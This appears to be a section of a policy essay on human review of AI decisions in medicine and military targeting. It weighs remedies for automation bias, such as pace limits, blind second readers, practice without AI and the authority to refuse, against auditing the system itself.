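Limiting the number of cases per hour is the most direct way to protect a reviewer's time, but researchers have hardly tested it. The indirect evidence is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists relied more on AI advice under time pressure, but automation bias did not become more frequent. Some researchers already limit viewing speed. In *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy*, doctors viewing video from a swallowed camera could not exceed ten frames per second, because the AI had removed most of the repetitive images, so a lesion might flash past. The study didn't compare speeds, so it doesn't show how much the limit helped.

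A limit on how many cases a reviewer handles per hour leaves some cases for someone else. If a radiologist goes from 20 scans an hour to 15, a queue forms, and the patients in it may come to harm too. The limit also does little good if the hospital still rewards speed, which Gaube and colleagues say encourages people to accept AI outputs quickly.

A second reviewer who can't see the first one's answer can catch some of the errors the first one misses, but fewer than if their misses were independent. Suppose the machine makes 100 errors, of which 60 are easy to spot and 40 are hard. One reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 15% of the hard ones, for a total of 60. Two such reviewers would together catch about 70, rather than the 84 expected if their misses were independent, because both tend to miss the hard ones. If either can overrule the machine, two reviewers will also wrongly overrule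 it more often than one would.

Breast screening programmes discuss some cases in consensus meetings, which take time. When AI replaced one of the two radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD, 38% more cases needed discussion, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. A programme can also keep both radiologists and add AI. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists found 105 cancers, and adding AI raised that to 115. Replacing one radiologist with AI would have found 110 or 111, with 704 women recalled for tests instead of 838.

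Reviewers who can see the earlier opinion may be more critical of a machine than of a colleague. In the cancer-enriched cohort, the odds that a second reader corrected a wrong first reading were about twice as high when that reading came from AI rather than a human. Final accuracy was still lower with AI (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the software raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

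### Practice without the system

Regular work without AI should keep reviewers' skills from fading, but it costs money and, on those days, the software's help. Gan and Gan use a simulation to show why an organisation might stop paying for it:

| Automatic checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| More informative | 99.3% | 21.5% |

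The simulated organisation minimises the combined cost of errors and training, so when the checker is very good, practice seems not worth the cost. Requiring staff to always be able to catch half of the errors without the checker would raise the organisation's costs by about 15%. Promising to retrain people after a failure isn't enough, because their skills keep fading until the training starts to help. If skills fade by 10% a month and new training starts to help only after four months, staff need to begin about 37% above the required level.

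Nuclear reactor operators in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. A radiology department could likewise require radiologists to read a minimum number of scans without AI and test them regularly on cases with known answers. It would also have to record how many scans they read this way. The US aviation regulator encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often, but government auditors found in 2016 that it was not well positioned to determine how often pilots did so.

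### The power to refuse, and a reason to use it

A reviewer may recognise an error and still let it through. A hospital discourages reviewers from rejecting drafts if accepting one takes a single click and rejecting it takes three minutes of paperwork. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing output targets that discourage scrutiny and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approval. These proposals are sensible, but there is little direct evidence on how many errors they prevent.

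Motivation also depends on the work itself. Faas and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that graded student tests, giving them 20 minutes for 82 answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. This makes better use of limited time, but it would miss errors the AI makes with high confidence.

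Giving senior people the authority to override a check can also weaken it. Before the strike on the school in Minab, senior officers had the power to approve targets despite alerts about old intelligence, and they used it. A stronger rule would keep such a target off the list until someone had checked a new source. That would delay some legitimate strikes, so commanders may resist it.

### What carries over to combat

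The answer depends mainly on how much time there is:

| Remedy | Planned target list | Weapon that fires within seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Possible, if analysts see the image before its label | Rarely possible |
| Evidence the reviewer can check | Useful, especially the age and source of the record | Useful only if the operator can read it at a glance |
| Planted errors | Possible in exercises, or on a list that can't reach a weapon | Simulators only |
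| Limits on cases per hour | Possible, but commanders get fewer targets | Impossible, because the enemy sets the pace |
| Blind second reviewer | Useful if that person has separate evidence | Rarely possible |
| Practice without the system | Possible | Simulators only, for most weapons |
| Authority to refuse | Essential | Limited to holding fire, which may cost the ship |

Limiting the pace of target review would be less disruptive than it sounds. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each takes about 167 hours of work, which a team with seven reviewers on duty at all times could finish in a day. In missile defence, commanders have to exercise judgment earlier, when they decide where, when and against what the automatic mode may fire.

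Armed forces can't easily use real operations to calculate the share of errors that reviewers catch. They could instead test reviewers on places whose use they have since established. For example, a test could show a clinic that used to be a barracks and label it as a barracks.

The enemy's ability to adapt is harder to deal with. Testing reviewers with planted errors based on last year's decoys will overstate how well they are doing, so someone has to play the enemy and keep inventing new decoys.

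Training is the easiest remedy to transfer. Kahn and colleagues think it may partly explain the West Point results, and the political declaration on military AI calls for training against automation bias. But Gan and Gan note that neither training nor instructions prevented this bias in earlier research. The doctors in Pakistan were also misled despite their training.

### The case for auditing the system instead

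All these remedies make sense only if a person should keep reviewing each case, but where the machine is measurably better, the review itself may do harm. Counts from the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues imply that the AI was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, and the doctors who had seen its answer were right in 82.6%. The doctors corrected 31 of the AI's 92 errors (34%) but ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 cases where the AI was right. Accepting every AI answer would have meant 36 fewer errors. Everett and colleagues also found that the AI alone, at 87%, scored at least as well as doctors using it, though that difference could be chance.

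Gaube and colleagues call the alternative systemic oversight. Staff could look for groups of patients for whom the system performs worse, and restrict or suspend the system when its performance declines. They could use the time saved to have experts reread random samples and to follow up patients. Rajpurkar has suggested independent certification bodies for this kind of AI, in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*.

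There are good objections. The dermatology experiment used exam-style questions and counted every error equally. A doctor who adds several harmless errors but stops one fatal one may be worth keeping. An audit, like Vara's ATMON, comes too late for patients who have already received wrong results. Doctors tend to make different mistakes from one another, but a bad software update can cause the same mistake in every hospital at once. And if doctors stop reviewing cases, the hospital may have no one with recent practice when it has to suspend the system.

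A hospital could address much of this by ending case review only where it has compared the machine alone with the machine plus a reviewer. The comparison would need to use the hospital's own patients and give serious errors more weight. The hospital would also need to keep some staff practised at reviewing cases and be able to restore full review within a day. The best candidates for ending case review are narrow tasks with reliable follow-up, such as screening for diabetic eye disease.

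The argument is much weaker for target lists. Armed forces can test a missile-defence system against known targets on a range, but nobody has published evidence that software chooses buildings or people to attack more accurately than a careful analyst. Unless someone later confirms what the target actually was, an audit could repeat an error in the target database. Removing the reviewer would also remove one of the few people who could question that error before the strike.
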